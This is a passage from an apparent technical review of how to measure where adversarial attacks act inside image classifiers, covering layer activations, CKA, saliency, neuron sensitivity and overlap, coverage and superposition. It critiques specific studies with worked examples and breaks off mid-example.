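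In a network with residual connections, the measured relative change depends partly on whether activations are recorded before or after a block's output is added to its input. If the input stays at 10 and the output goes from 1 to −1, the output changes by 200%, but the sum goes from 11 to 9, a change of only 18%. Two papers that record activations at different points could therefore report different profiles for the same attack.

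Convolutional networks show a similar trend with depth. *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE* (2024) cites earlier work in which the similarity between clean and adversarial representations was high in early layers and close to zero at the end of undefended networks. Any successful attack should produce roughly this pattern, because a small change in the pixels has to become a large change in the logits somewhere in the network. The layer where similarity starts to fall and the steepness of the fall are therefore more useful for comparing attacks.

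Cantareira, Mello and Paulovich (2021), in *Explainable Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks Using Activation Profiles*, built a visual tool to find where in the network an altered image's activations diverge from the original's. It reduces each layer's activations to one number, chosen so that images with similar activations get similar numbers, and draws each image as a line through the layers. The altered image's line starts close to the original's and then separates from it. Cantareira and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't hold all the information in a layer, so the tool is better for choosing which layers to inspect than for measuring how much the attack disturbs them.

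If the original image isn't available, a researcher can compare the altered image's activations with the average activations of each class. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) did this layer by layer in ResNet-20 and detected 80.28% of adversarial examples with a single threshold.

The layer profile also depends on how the victim was trained. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) found that clean and adversarial representations differ greatly in ordinary networks but are very similar in networks trained on adversarial examples. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers fine-tuned on perturbed images, such as blurred ones, tend to reach the correct answer at an earlier layer than the original model. A layer profile, like a success rate, therefore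 describes an attack on a particular victim.

### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares a whole set of images at once. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare the layers of different networks. Put the clean activations in a table X with one row per image and one column per neuron, put the altered ones in a table Y, and subtract from each column its own average. The simplest version is:

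CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The norm here is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and a high score means that images that are close together in X are also close together in Y. Multiplying all of a layer's activations by the same number doesn't change CKA, so it avoids the problem of scale.

But it also ignores some changes that an attack might make. Suppose a layer has one neuron, whose activations for three clean images are 1, 2 and 3:

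| Altered activations | Total change / total clean activation | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 50% | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 67% | 1 |
| 1, 3, 1 | 50% | 0 |

In the first row, the attack adds the same amount to every image, and subtracting the averages removes it. A universal perturbation could have a similar effect. In the second row, the first and third images have swapped places, as if an attack had turned cats into dogs and dogs into cats. CKA is still 1 because it ignores rotations and reflections of the activations.

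Kornblith and colleagues had good reason to ignore rotations when comparing separately trained networks. The fifth neuron of one network may play the same role as the eightieth in the other, so a measure that matched neurons by position would be useless. An evaluator of attacks runs clean and altered images through the same network, so each neuron can be compared with itself. Ignoring rotations then discards information, so it makes sense to report a relative distance alongside CKA.

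CKA has an advantage over older measures such as canonical correlation, which are unaffected by any invertible linear transformation. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any such measure cannot distinguish representations once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are images. This would happen often with a few hundred adversarial examples and thousands of neurons per layer.

CKA scores also depend on the scale at which a researcher compares images. *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) compared two types of network and found that a CKA variant sensitive to small-scale structure gave different results from standard CKA. A claim that an attack "hardly changes" a layer should therefore rest on more than one measure.

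### Heat maps with a noise control

Any change to a picture moves some activations, so researchers need to separate the effect of an attack from that of an equally large random change. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks* (Renkhoff, Tan and colleagues, 2023) used Gaussian noise for this. The researchers took five ImageNet pictures from each of 1,000 categories and attacked VGG-16 with DLFuzz, a testing tool that tries to change the label and activate many neurons at once. DLFuzz found adversarial examples for 48% of the pictures. For each perturbation, the researchers generated noise with the same mean and standard deviation. They made a Grad-CAM heat map at every convolutional layer and computed its cosine similarity with the heat map of the original picture.

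The adversarial images changed the heat maps more than the noise did, and their effects also varied more from image to image. The largest differences were in the first layers of the network's fourth and fifth blocks. The noise had the same mean and spread as the adversarial perturbations, so perturbation size can't explain the gap.

Gaussian noise has no spatial pattern, but an attack may produce edges or smooth patches that disturb early filters whether or not they cause an error. An attack may therefore disturb these filters more than noise does because of its pattern alone. A perturbation made for a different picture would be a useful second control because it would have the same kind of pattern.

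Grad-CAM also draws its map for one label. If the map follows the model's answer, it will change whenever the answer does, which happens with every successful attack and less often with noise. Keeping the map on the original label would remove this effect. (The formula printed in the paper takes the gradient of the loss on a layer's weights, which is not how Grad-CAM normally works, so it is hard to tell exactly what the maps contain.)

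Renkhoff and colleagues also conclude that an attack often needs to "compromise" only a few layers. They count a layer as compromised when its heat map differs from the original's by more than the median difference under noise. Half of the noisy images therefore exceed the threshold in each layer, so noise alone compromises 6.5 of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers on average. Adversarial images compromised a layer about 40% to 80% of the time, depending on the strength of the perturbation, and the low end of that range is below the 50% for noise.

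Some adversarial examples fooled the network even though the heat maps showed no compromised layers. The heat maps must have missed changes in every layer, because VGG-16 is a simple chain in which each layer receives only the output of the one before. If any layer's activations had stayed exactly the same, the network's answer would have too.

The effect of strength is also odd. The researchers scaled each perturbation to between a quarter and four times its original size. The similarity curves at quarter strength looked almost the same as those at double and quadruple strength, while those at half and full strength formed a separate pair. It is hard to see why a perturbation would behave more like one 16 times as large than one twice as large, and this may point to a fault in the measurement.

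### Parameter saliency, step by step

Activation measures show how large the disturbance has become by the time it reaches a layer, but not which weights the loss depends on. Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) proposed parameter saliency to identify those weights in *Where do Models go Wrong?*. It scores every filter, a small group of weights that a convolutional layer slides across the image to detect one pattern.

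The calculation starts with the loss for one image and its true label. The researcher computes the gradient of the loss on every weight and drops the sign:

s_i = |∂L/∂θ_i|

Here θ_i is one of the weights. The researcher then averages the absolute gradients over the weights in each filter. If a filter in a late layer has four weights with gradients of 0.02, −0.04, 0.01 and 0.05, its average is 0.03.

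These averages still can't be compared across layers. Levin and colleagues found that gradients in ResNet-50, averaged over all the images, were larger in early layers. They suggest this is because early filters detect edges and textures that appear in most pictures, are fewer in number, and have effects that build up through the network. A large gradient in an early layer is therefore weak evidence about any particular mistake.

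The last step therefore compares each filter with its own usual behaviour:

ŝ_k = |s̄_k − μ_k| / σ_k

Here s̄_k is the average for filter k on this image, and μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of that average over a validation set. The validation set must exclude training images, because training pushes the gradients on those images close to zero. Suppose the late filter, with an average of 0.03 on this image, has a validation mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01. Its saliency is (0.03 − 0.02) / 0.01 = 1. An early filter with an average of 0.20, a validation mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.10 has a saliency of 1.5. The early filter's value was almost seven times the late filter's before this step and is 1.5 times as large after it.

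Because saliency uses an absolute value, a filter can score highly when the loss depends on it unusually little, as one would expect when the model is right and very confident. For example, if the late filter's average gradient were zero, its saliency would be |0 − 0.02| / 0.01 = 2, twice as high as before.

Levin and colleagues tested whether salient filters matter by switching them off on ImageNet images that ResNet-50 had misclassified. Switching off the 100 most salient filters lowered confidence in the wrong label by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for random filters. Switching off around 30 corrected the most images, 12%. They also adjusted only the 150 most salient filters (about 0.6% of the total) by one training step on a single misclassified image. This corrected as many images as adjusting the entire network.

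These are good reasons to think the scores identify influential filters. They are weaker evidence that the filters are faulty, because switching off salient filters also lowered the model's confidence on images it had classified correctly. The tests also used ordinary mistakes, so they don't show that the scores work equally well for images altered by an attack.

### The profiles of five attacks

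Souri and colleagues applied parameter saliency to five attacks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. They sorted the filters in each layer from most to least salient, averaged the results over many images and plotted them from the first layer to the last. The table shows where each attack's saliency was concentrated for a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, and the network's accuracy on the attacked images. Its accuracy before any attack was 94.0%.

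| Attack | Most salient layers | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | final | 2.1% |
| CW (L2) | final | 0.1% |
| Patch | final | 79.0% |
| DeepFool | earlier | 7.4% |
| CW (L-infinity) | almost all | 13.5% |

The profiles for PGD, the patch and the L2 version of CW were similar in shape but different in height. Souri and colleagues found much the same pattern for each attack on three other architectures, and qualitative similarities between the two datasets. They conclude that attacks target different parts of the network.

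The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, because it recurs across four architectures. But the researchers used the same attack settings on every architecture, so a pattern caused by a difference in settings between the attacks would also recur.

The paper is also unclear about which images went into the averages. The main text describes an average over the entire test set. If that is right, the patch's profile mostly describes failed attacks, since the network still classified 79.0% of those images correctly. The appendix instead restricts the profiles to images that the network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. This is the better choice, but it means the two attacks' profiles cover very different groups of images. The drop in accuracy implies that PGD's profile covers at least 92% of the test images, while the patch's may cover as few as 15%. Those 15% are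 probably unusually easy to attack, and their profile might have been unusual under PGD too.

Even these shares are approximate, because the accuracy figures come from sets that mix budgets of 4, 8 and 16 on the 0–255 scale, while the CIFAR-10 profiles use 16 for PGD and the L-infinity version of CW. The figure's caption also gives no budget or size for the patch, and patches elsewhere in the paper are 4, 8 or 16 pixels wide.

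A shared L-infinity budget wouldn't make the perturbations equal in L2 norm. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. If PGD changes every value by 16, the L2 norm is 16 · √3,072, or about 887. A 4 × 4 patch with the same budget changes 48 values, so its L2 norm is at most 111, an eighth as much. DeepFool and the L2 version of CW have no fixed budget. Any of these differences could affect how strongly an attack disturbs each layer.

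### Confidence alone can change the profile

Saliency also depends on how confident the model is in its wrong answer, and Souri and colleagues don't report confidence. The problem begins with the loss, which for most classifiers is the negative logarithm of the true label's probability. Its gradient on the logit of label j is:

∂L/∂z_j = p_j − y_j

Here p_j is the model's probability for label j, and y_j is 1 for the true label and 0 for the others. Take a model with two labels, the first of which is correct, so that y = (1, 0):

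| The model's answer | Probabilities p | Gradient p − y |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently right | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| On the boundary | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Confidently wrong | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |

The gradient is twice as large for the confident error as for the image on the boundary. By the chain rule, the same factor carries through to every weight. With two labels, the result is simply:

∂L/∂θ_i = p_wrong · ∂(z_wrong − z_true)/∂θ_i

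The second part shows how the weight affects the balance between the labels, and p_wrong is the confidence in the wrong one. Two attacks could work through the network in the same way, with the same second part for every weight, and still produce gradients that differ by a factor of two because p_wrong differs. Such a difference is likely here because DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, while PGD keeps raising the loss.

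Standardising doesn't remove it, because both attacks share the same validation means and standard deviations. It can even change which layer stands out. Here are the two filters from before, first on the boundary and then with every gradient doubled:

| | Early filter | Late filter |
|---|---|---|
| Validation mean | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Validation standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Average gradient on the boundary | 0.20 | 0.03 |
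| Saliency on the boundary | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Average gradient, confident error | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Saliency, confident error | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The early filter is more salient on the boundary, but the late one becomes more salient for the confident error, even though only the confidence has changed. These numbers are invented, and whether real filters behave this way depends on their means and standard deviations. But the example produces the same contrast that Souri and colleagues found between DeepFool and PGD.

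Levin and colleagues' results make this explanation more plausible. Without any attack, images that ResNet-50 misclassified were on average most salient in deep layers, while those it classified correctly were often most salient in early ones. PGD's profile therefore looks like that of an ordinary mistake. DeepFool images, which the model only just misclassifies, have a profile more like that of a correct answer.

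The L2 version of CW is the best evidence against the confidence explanation. Souri and colleagues set its confidence parameter to 0, so its objective didn't reward going past the decision boundary and penalised larger perturbations. If its images were near the boundary, confidence couldn't explain why its profile resembles PGD's rather than DeepFool's. But the researchers also gave success 100 or 1,000 times the weight of perturbation size, so the attack may well have overshot the boundary. We can't tell whether it did without the confidence values.

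Three changes would give a much clearer answer. The researchers could compare the attacks only on images that all of them fooled. They could stop PGD at the decision boundary, or push DeepFool's images further until the model is as confident in the wrong label as it is under PGD. And they could compute saliency from the gradient of z_wrong − z_true instead of the loss, for both the attacked images and the validation set, which would remove the factor p_wrong. If DeepFool still stood out in the early layers, that would be good evidence of a different mechanism.

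Two attacks could have identical profiles and still act through entirely different filters, because Souri and colleagues sorted the filters in each layer by saliency before averaging. The first position in a layer therefore holds whichever filter scored highest on each image.

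## Which neurons does the attack act through?

In a convolutional layer, researchers usually treat the whole output of one filter as a single neuron, so a layer with 512 filters has 512 neurons. To find out whether two attacks use the same filters, an evaluator has to score each filter separately.

### Neuron sensitivity

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019) proposed a simple score in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*. A neuron's sensitivity is the average change in its output when an attack alters the input:

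σ = (1/N) Σ ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₁ / d

F(x) is the neuron's output for image x, d is the number of values in that output, and the sum runs over N images. Suppose a filter outputs 1, 0, 2 and 1 at four positions in the clean image and 1, 2, 2 and 0 in the altered one. The absolute changes add up to 3, an average of 0.75 per position. If the average is 0.25 on a second image, the neuron's sensitivity over the two images is 0.5.

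Like the raw distance for a whole layer, this score depends on the scale of the activations. Zhang and colleagues therefore also divide the change by the clean output, but this ratio is unreliable when the clean output is near zero. In VGG-16 under PGD with a budget of 8, the ratio rose from 1.54 at the twelfth convolutional layer to 20.59 just after the next step, which sets negative values to zero. The jump probably comes from dividing by smaller clean outputs, because setting negative values to zero can't move two numbers further apart. Zhang and colleagues instead conclude that this step amplifies the disturbance. Dividing the change by the neuron's usual spread over clean images would be more reliable.

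### Attacks with different targets

Zhang and colleagues used sensitivity to compare PGD attacks aimed at different labels. For each of the ten CIFAR-10 labels, they took images from the other nine classes, used PGD to push them towards that label, and kept the successful attacks. They did the same with a ResNet-18 and ten ImageNet classes. This gave ten lists of sensitive neurons for each layer, one per label. They then divided the number of neurons that appeared in all ten lists by the number that appeared in at least one.

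In both networks, the lists were very similar in the lower layers and differed a lot in the upper ones. The researchers suggest that lower layers detect edges and textures common to all classes, while upper layers detect patterns specific to particular classes.

The agreement in the lower layers is too strong to be due to chance. If each list held 20 neurons picked at random from a layer of 64, the probability that a given neuron would appear in all ten lists would be (20/64)¹⁰, or about 1 in 113,000. But some early filters may react strongly to any fine pattern, including random noise, and these would appear in every list regardless of the attack.

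The experiment also used only one attack algorithm, so it shows the effect of the target, not of the method. But it suggests that evaluators should compare two methods on images where both produce the same wrong label. If PGD makes a model label cats as dogs and DeepFool makes it label them as frogs, the two attacks will probably disturb different neurons in the upper layers simply because the labels differ.

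A second measure in the study, Levenshtein similarity, accounts for the order of the neurons. It counts the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one list into the other, divides by the combined length of the lists, and subtracts the result from 1. Two lists of 20 neurons with none in common need 20 replacements, so they still score 1 − 20/40 = 0.5.

A score slightly above 0.5 therefore means very little agreement. Zhang and colleagues report an average score of 0.554 on CIFAR-10 between the 20 most sensitive neurons and the 20 that contributed most to the target label. The lowest score was 0.46, which is impossible under the printed formula if both lists have the same length. Their code may have used a different version of the formula, so it is unclear how much agreement these scores represent.

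### How much overlap is more than chance?

It is easier to interpret a plain count of shared neurons. The evaluator ranks a layer's neurons by sensitivity under each attack, takes the top k from each ranking, and counts how many appear in both. Here are invented sensitivities for a layer of ten neurons:

| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
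| Attack A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Attack B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

With k = 3, attack A's list is neurons 2, 7 and 5, and attack B's is 7, 9 and 2. The lists share two of their three neurons, an overlap of 67%. But two lists of k neurons chosen at random from a layer of n share k²/n neurons on average, which is 0.9 here, and they share at least two about 18% of the time. This overlap is therefore weak evidence that the attacks use the same neurons.

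The chance level also depends on the width of the layer. If s is the number of shared neurons, this score corrects for it:

corrected overlap = (s − k²/n) / (k − k²/n)

It is 1 when the lists are identical and 0 when they share only as many neurons as chance predicts. Suppose two attacks share 10 of their top 20 neurons in a narrow layer and again in a wide one:

| Neurons in the layer | Shared | Expected by chance | Overlap | Corrected overlap |
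|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 10 | 6.25 | 50% | 0.27 |
| 512 | 10 | 0.78 | 50% | 0.48 |

Without the correction, early layers tend to show more overlap just because they are often narrower. The evaluator can also avoid this by taking the top 10% of each layer, which makes the overlap expected by chance 10% in every layer.

The overlap between random lists is still easy to exceed, so the noise control that Renkhoff and colleagues used for heat maps is useful here too. If attacks A and B share 10 of 20 neurons, but A shares 9 with equally large noise, most of the overlap isn't specific to the attacks.

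The evaluator can also check how stable an attack's list is by splitting the images in half and comparing attack A's lists from the two halves. If those lists share 18 of 20 neurons, an overlap of 10 between A's and B's lists is good evidence that the attacks differ. If they share only 11, the lists are too unstable to tell the attacks apart.

### Large changes that don't affect the answer

A neuron can change a lot without affecting the network's answer. This is easiest to see just before the logits, where the network multiplies each neuron's activation by one weight per label and adds up the results. The wrong label's lead over the true one therefore changes by:

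change in lead = Σ (a′ − a) · (w_wrong − w_true)

Here a and a′ are a neuron's activations before and after the attack, and w_wrong and w_true are its weights for the two labels. For example:

| Neuron | Change in activation | Weight for wrong label | Weight for true label | Change in lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | +1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | +2 |
| 3 | −2 | −0.1 | 0.9 | +2 |

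Neuron 1 is the most sensitive, but it contributes nothing to the error. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) address this problem in *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*. They multiply each activation by its weight and compute a confidence interval for the product, once over clean images of a class and once over altered ones. They rank neurons by the gap between the two intervals. These rankings were more stable than rankings based on the difference between a single pair of images.

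The study used only PGD, but the calculation works for any attack. An evaluator could rank neurons by their contribution to the change in lead and compute the overlap from those rankings. The formula is exact only in the last step before the logits, because an earlier neuron's effect depends on how later layers process its output.

### Neurons for the true label and the wrong one

*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, by Kulkarni and Weng (2024), groups neurons by the label they support. In one version, the researchers switch off a neuron and measure how far a label's logit falls on images of that class. The neurons with the largest falls are the important ones for that label. For each group, they compute:

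Δ_c = average of [A_c(x′) − A_c(x)]

A_c is the activation of the neurons important to label c. Unlike neuron sensitivity, Δ_c keeps the sign of the change, so it shows whether an attack raises or lowers the activation of those neurons.

Kulkarni and Weng ran a 50-step PGD attack on five CIFAR-10 models that had some resistance to attacks. The table lists each model by its training method and gives changes as percentages of the original activation.

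| Model | Success: true label's neurons | Success: post-attack label's neurons | Failure: true label's neurons | Failure: other labels' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | −17.8 | +15.8 | −51.0 | −19.9 |
| NuAT | −62.7 | +56.9 | −84.8 | −6.6 |
| OAAT | −21.5 | +20.3 | −52.4 | −14.4 |
| DAJAT | −44.8 | +46.6 | −39.8 | +5.1 |
| TRADES-AWP | −19.8 | +23.3 | −13.4 | +13.4 |
| Average | −33.3 | +32.6 | −48.3 | −4.5 |

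When the attack succeeded, the true label's neurons became less active, the post-attack label's neurons became more active, and the rest barely changed. When the attack failed, the true label's neurons still became less active, so suppressing them is not enough to change the answer. In three models, their activity fell further in failed attacks than in successful ones.

Kulkarni and Weng also say that failed attacks reduce the activation of all neurons. This is true on average, but in DAJAT and TRADES-AWP, other labels' neurons became more active.

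Part of the difference between successful and failed attacks comes from how it is measured. For a successful attack, the measure uses only the neurons of the label the network chose, which would normally have to become more active for that label to be chosen. For a failed attack, it averages over the neurons of all nine wrong labels, which can hide a large rise for one of them. A fairer measure for failed attacks would use the neurons of the wrong label that came closest to being chosen.

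The similar percentages for the two groups can also mislead. Suppose the true label's neurons fall from 2.0 to 1.4 and the wrong label's rise from 0.5 to 0.65. Both change by 30%, but the fall of 0.6 is four times the rise of 0.15. Reporting both absolute and relative changes would prevent this confusion.

*Can the state of relevant neurons in a deep neural networks serve* (Granda, Tuytelaars and Oramas, 2020) links neurons to labels with a regression that predicts the label from as few neurons as possible. For each class, the researchers used it to list the relevant neurons for clean CIFAR-10 images, then for images that JSMA had pushed into that class. The two lists shared 20 to 40 neurons. Whether that is more than chance would produce depends on the length of the lists. Two random lists of 200 from 10,000 neurons share 4 on average, while two lists of 500 share 25.

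In this study, the altered images' activations on the neurons relevant to a class were close to those of clean images from the class JSMA was targeting. On randomly chosen neurons, which served as the control, the distances between activations did not separate the classes or distinguish altered images from clean ones.

### A defence that keeps only one label's neurons

Kulkarni and Weng turned their finding into a defence that needs no training. The network first predicts a label for the image with a little random noise added. It then processes the image again, keeping only the neurons in one late layer that are important to that label. If an attack works by activating neurons important to another label, this should remove much of its effect.

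The researchers tested the defence with AutoAttack and with a harder test, which counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all nine attacks. Six of the nine create their altered images using the undefended model. The table shows the percentage of images the TRADES-AWP model classified correctly with 50 of 640 neurons kept.

| Noise | Neurons kept | AutoAttack | All nine attacks |
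|---|---|---|---|
| no | all | 56.17 | 56.12 |
| yes | all | 56.19 | 56.14 |
| yes | 50 random ones per label | 56.20 | 56.15 |
| no | 50 most important per label | 58.59 | 56.12 |
| yes | 50 most important per label | 59.61 | 57.88 |

Without noise, the gain disappears in the harder test. An image that fools the undefended model also produces a wrong guess in the first pass, and the defence then keeps the neurons for the wrong label. With noise, the full defence gained 1.76 points, and accuracy on clean images fell from 85.36% to 85.17%. Across eleven models on three datasets, the gains in the harder test ranged from 0.8 to 3.0 points.

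The gains are small, but random neurons gave almost none, so the ranking seems to identify neurons that matter under attack. Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they trained a network to keep its sensitive neurons stable. Accuracy under PGD rose from 37.4% to 39.6%, whereas stabilising random neurons lowered it to 35.5%.

### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage measures how much of a network's range of activity a set of inputs reaches. The idea comes from software testing, where a bug may go unnoticed in a line of code that the tests never run. Researchers hoped that inputs with high coverage would expose more of a network's errors. DLFuzz, the tool that Renkhoff and colleagues used to attack VGG-16, is designed to activate many neurons for this reason.

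In *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*, Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021) bring together 23 measures, five of which concern neurons. Three of the five are forms of coverage, and all three start from the lowest and highest outputs of each neuron on the training images:

- **k-multisection coverage** divides each neuron's range into equal sections, 100 in this study, and gives the share of sections that the inputs reach.
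- **Boundary coverage** counts two zones per neuron, one above its range and one below, and gives the share of these zones that the inputs reach.
- **Strong activation coverage** gives the share of neurons that at least one input drives above their range.

The other two measures are neuron sensitivity and neuron uncertainty, which is the variance of a neuron's output averaged over the images. The researchers used these two to compare defended models and used coverage to judge the test images.

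Their results show that coverage poorly predicts how many errors an attack causes. The next table gives percentages for an undefended ResNet-18 that classified 89.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. NAttack and SPSA are black-box attacks.

| Attack | Accuracy under attack | k-multisection | Boundary | Strong activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (L1) | 51.5 | 90.2 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| PGD (L2) | 0.9 | 92.0 | 15.4 | 12.6 |
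| PGD (L-infinity) | 0.0 | 93.2 | 27.8 | 27.3 |
| NAttack | 0.0 | 88.9 | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| SPSA | 8.8 | 88.3 | 7.7 | 3.0 |

NAttack and the L-infinity version of PGD both reduced accuracy to zero, but the boundary coverage of L-infinity PGD was four times that of NAttack. NAttack's coverage was also slightly lower than that of the L1 version of PGD, which left more than half the images correctly classified. An evaluator who chose test images by coverage would have passed over NAttack, even though it was one of the two most successful attacks.

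Guo and colleagues conclude that L-infinity attacks have significantly higher coverage than L1 and L2 attacks. On CIFAR-10 this may partly reflect larger perturbations, because the average relative distortion also rose from 0.7% for L1 PGD to 1.9% for L2 and 5.4% for L-infinity. The pattern doesn't hold on ImageNet, where L1 PGD had higher boundary coverage than L-infinity PGD both on the undefended ResNet-50 (91.3% vs. 90.6%) and on a model trained on PGD's adversarial examples (92.8% vs. 57.4%).

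They also recommend black-box attacks partly because these cover more neurons. But on the undefended CIFAR-10 model, the black-box attacks NAttack and SPSA had the lowest k-multisection coverage of all the attacks tested.

Coverage can't distinguish a rare effect from a constant one, because one extreme image is enough to cover a neuron. Suppose one attack drives each of 100 neurons out of range on a single image, while another drives the same ten neurons out of range on every image. The first has ten times the coverage, though the second has a much more consistent effect. Coverage also never falls as the evaluator adds images, so a comparison needs the same number of images for each attack.

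Interpreting an attack's neuron coverage requires knowing the coverage of the unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, many attacks on defended and undefended models had a boundary coverage of around 7%, which could be the same as for unaltered test images. The analogy with software coverage is also loose, since a network computes every neuron for every input and has nothing quite like a line of code that never runs.

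### Why a single neuron may be the wrong unit

All these measures rely on a neuron representing roughly the same thing whenever its activation changes. This may be false if the network stores features in superposition. In this theory, each feature (a property the network represents, such as fur or wheels) corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but it can store more features if their directions overlap. Each neuron then helps represent several features.

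Here is an invented layer with two neurons and three features:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 | 0 |
| Wheels | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Feathers | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Suppose attack A adds the wheel feature and attack B adds the feather feature. Both change neuron 1 by 0.5 and neuron 2 by 0.87 in absolute value, so each neuron's sensitivity is the same for both attacks, even though the attacks add different features.

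Keeping the signs would distinguish these two attacks, but not every pair. Adding half a unit each of wheels and feathers changes the neurons by (−0.5, 0), the same change as removing half a unit of fur. To decide between the two explanations, a researcher has to make a further assumption, usually that only a few features change at once.

Overlapping directions also cause interference. If v_j is the direction of feature j (with length 1) and a_j is its strength, a later layer that reads the feature from the activations h gets:

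v_j · h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i), summed over all other features i

In the example, adding one unit of wheels lowers the reading for fur by 0.5, even though the fur hasn't changed. Most features are absent from any ordinary image, so these errors stay small. But an attacker can choose a combination of features whose errors add up.

### Do attacks exploit interference?

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on small artificial networks. Each input contains evidence for several classes. The network compresses the input into a few dimensions, then has to name the class with the most evidence. The researchers can calculate the right answer for any input, so they know whether an altered input still belongs to its original class.

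For a linear network, the most efficient attack from class j to class t is:

δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_t − w_j)

W is the weight matrix that compresses the input, and w_t and w_j are the directions the network reads for classes t and j. PGD's perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this formula, compared with about 0 for random directions. But the formula is also the gradient of class t's lead over class j, and PGD follows gradients, so the two should agree closely in a linear network whether or not it has superposition.

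Changing the amount of superposition is a better test. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. More classes also give an attacker more wrong answers to aim for, but that can't fully explain the drop, because a network with 20 classes and five dimensions had 33.5% robust accuracy.

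The study also suggests that attacks transfer between networks because the networks arrange their features in the same way. When correlations in the training data forced separately trained networks into the same arrangement, 98% of attacks transferred. When the data had no correlations, the arrangements varied and 5% transferred.

The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the logits. They used the directions of the ten labels to predict how an attack would affect the eight labels other than the original and the target. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Some of that drop follows from geometry, because an attack has few directions available in two dimensions.

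Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten also did little to stop the attacks. It reduced the average overlap between label directions from 0.61 to 0.12, but raised accuracy under attack only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Interference near the logits may therefore influence the form an attack takes without being the main reason it succeeds. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, and say other causes may dominate in some networks.

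### Comparing attacks by their features

The artificial networks also allow a direct comparison of attacks, since the most efficient perturbation is known. With 90 classes and 30 dimensions, the perturbations had these cosine similarities with it:

| Attack | How it finds a perturbation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | follows the gradient | 0.97 |
| SPSA | estimates the gradient from the model's outputs | 0.79 |
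| Square | tries random squares | 0.55 |

Stevinson and colleagues see this as preliminary evidence that attacks without gradients also exploit interference. The lower scores could mean that SPSA and Square partly rely on something else, or only that more of their perturbation is wasted. To tell which, an evaluator could remove the part of the perturbation along the most efficient direction and check whether the rest still fools the network.

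Researchers don't know a large network's features in advance, so they have to learn them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Stevinson and colleagues applied existing sparse autoencoders to a CLIP vision transformer, turning 768 activations into 49,152 possible features. They compared the active features in 10,000 images from successful L-infinity attacks with those in the clean images and in images with random noise. They describe this work as exploratory, and it doesn't compare different attacks.

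They did check how much information the dictionary loses. They replaced a layer's activations with the autoencoder's version and let the network continue from there:

| Layer | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 99% | 2% |
| 5 | 99% | 1% |
| 8 | 99% | 1% |
| 11 (last) | 86% | 11% |

The features represent the three earlier layers fairly accurately. In the last layer, the replacement changes one in seven clean answers and undoes some of the attacks, so a comparison there could miss part of an attack's effect.

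The overlap measure works for features as well as for neurons. An evaluator can list the 100 features that change most under each attack. Two random lists from a dictionary of 49,152 features would share only 0.2 on average. But many features are hardly ever active, so the chance overlap is actually higher, which makes the comparisons with noise and between halves of the images even more important. Repeating the measurement with a second dictionary for the same layer would show whether the result depends on how the first dictionary divided the activations into features.

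## Which parts of the input does the attack exploit?

Neurons respond to particular parts of an image, so an evaluator can also ask which parts an attack exploits. Papers take this question to mean three different things: where the attack changed the pixels, where the model's saliency moved, and which regions the error depends on. These can be three different parts of the image.

In an invented example, an attack makes a model label a picture of a dog as "cat", with the "cat" logit 2.0 higher than the "dog" logit. The evaluator divides the picture into four equal regions. Energy is the sum of the squared pixel changes in a region, and the last column gives the "cat" logit minus the "dog" logit after the evaluator restores the original pixels in that region alone.

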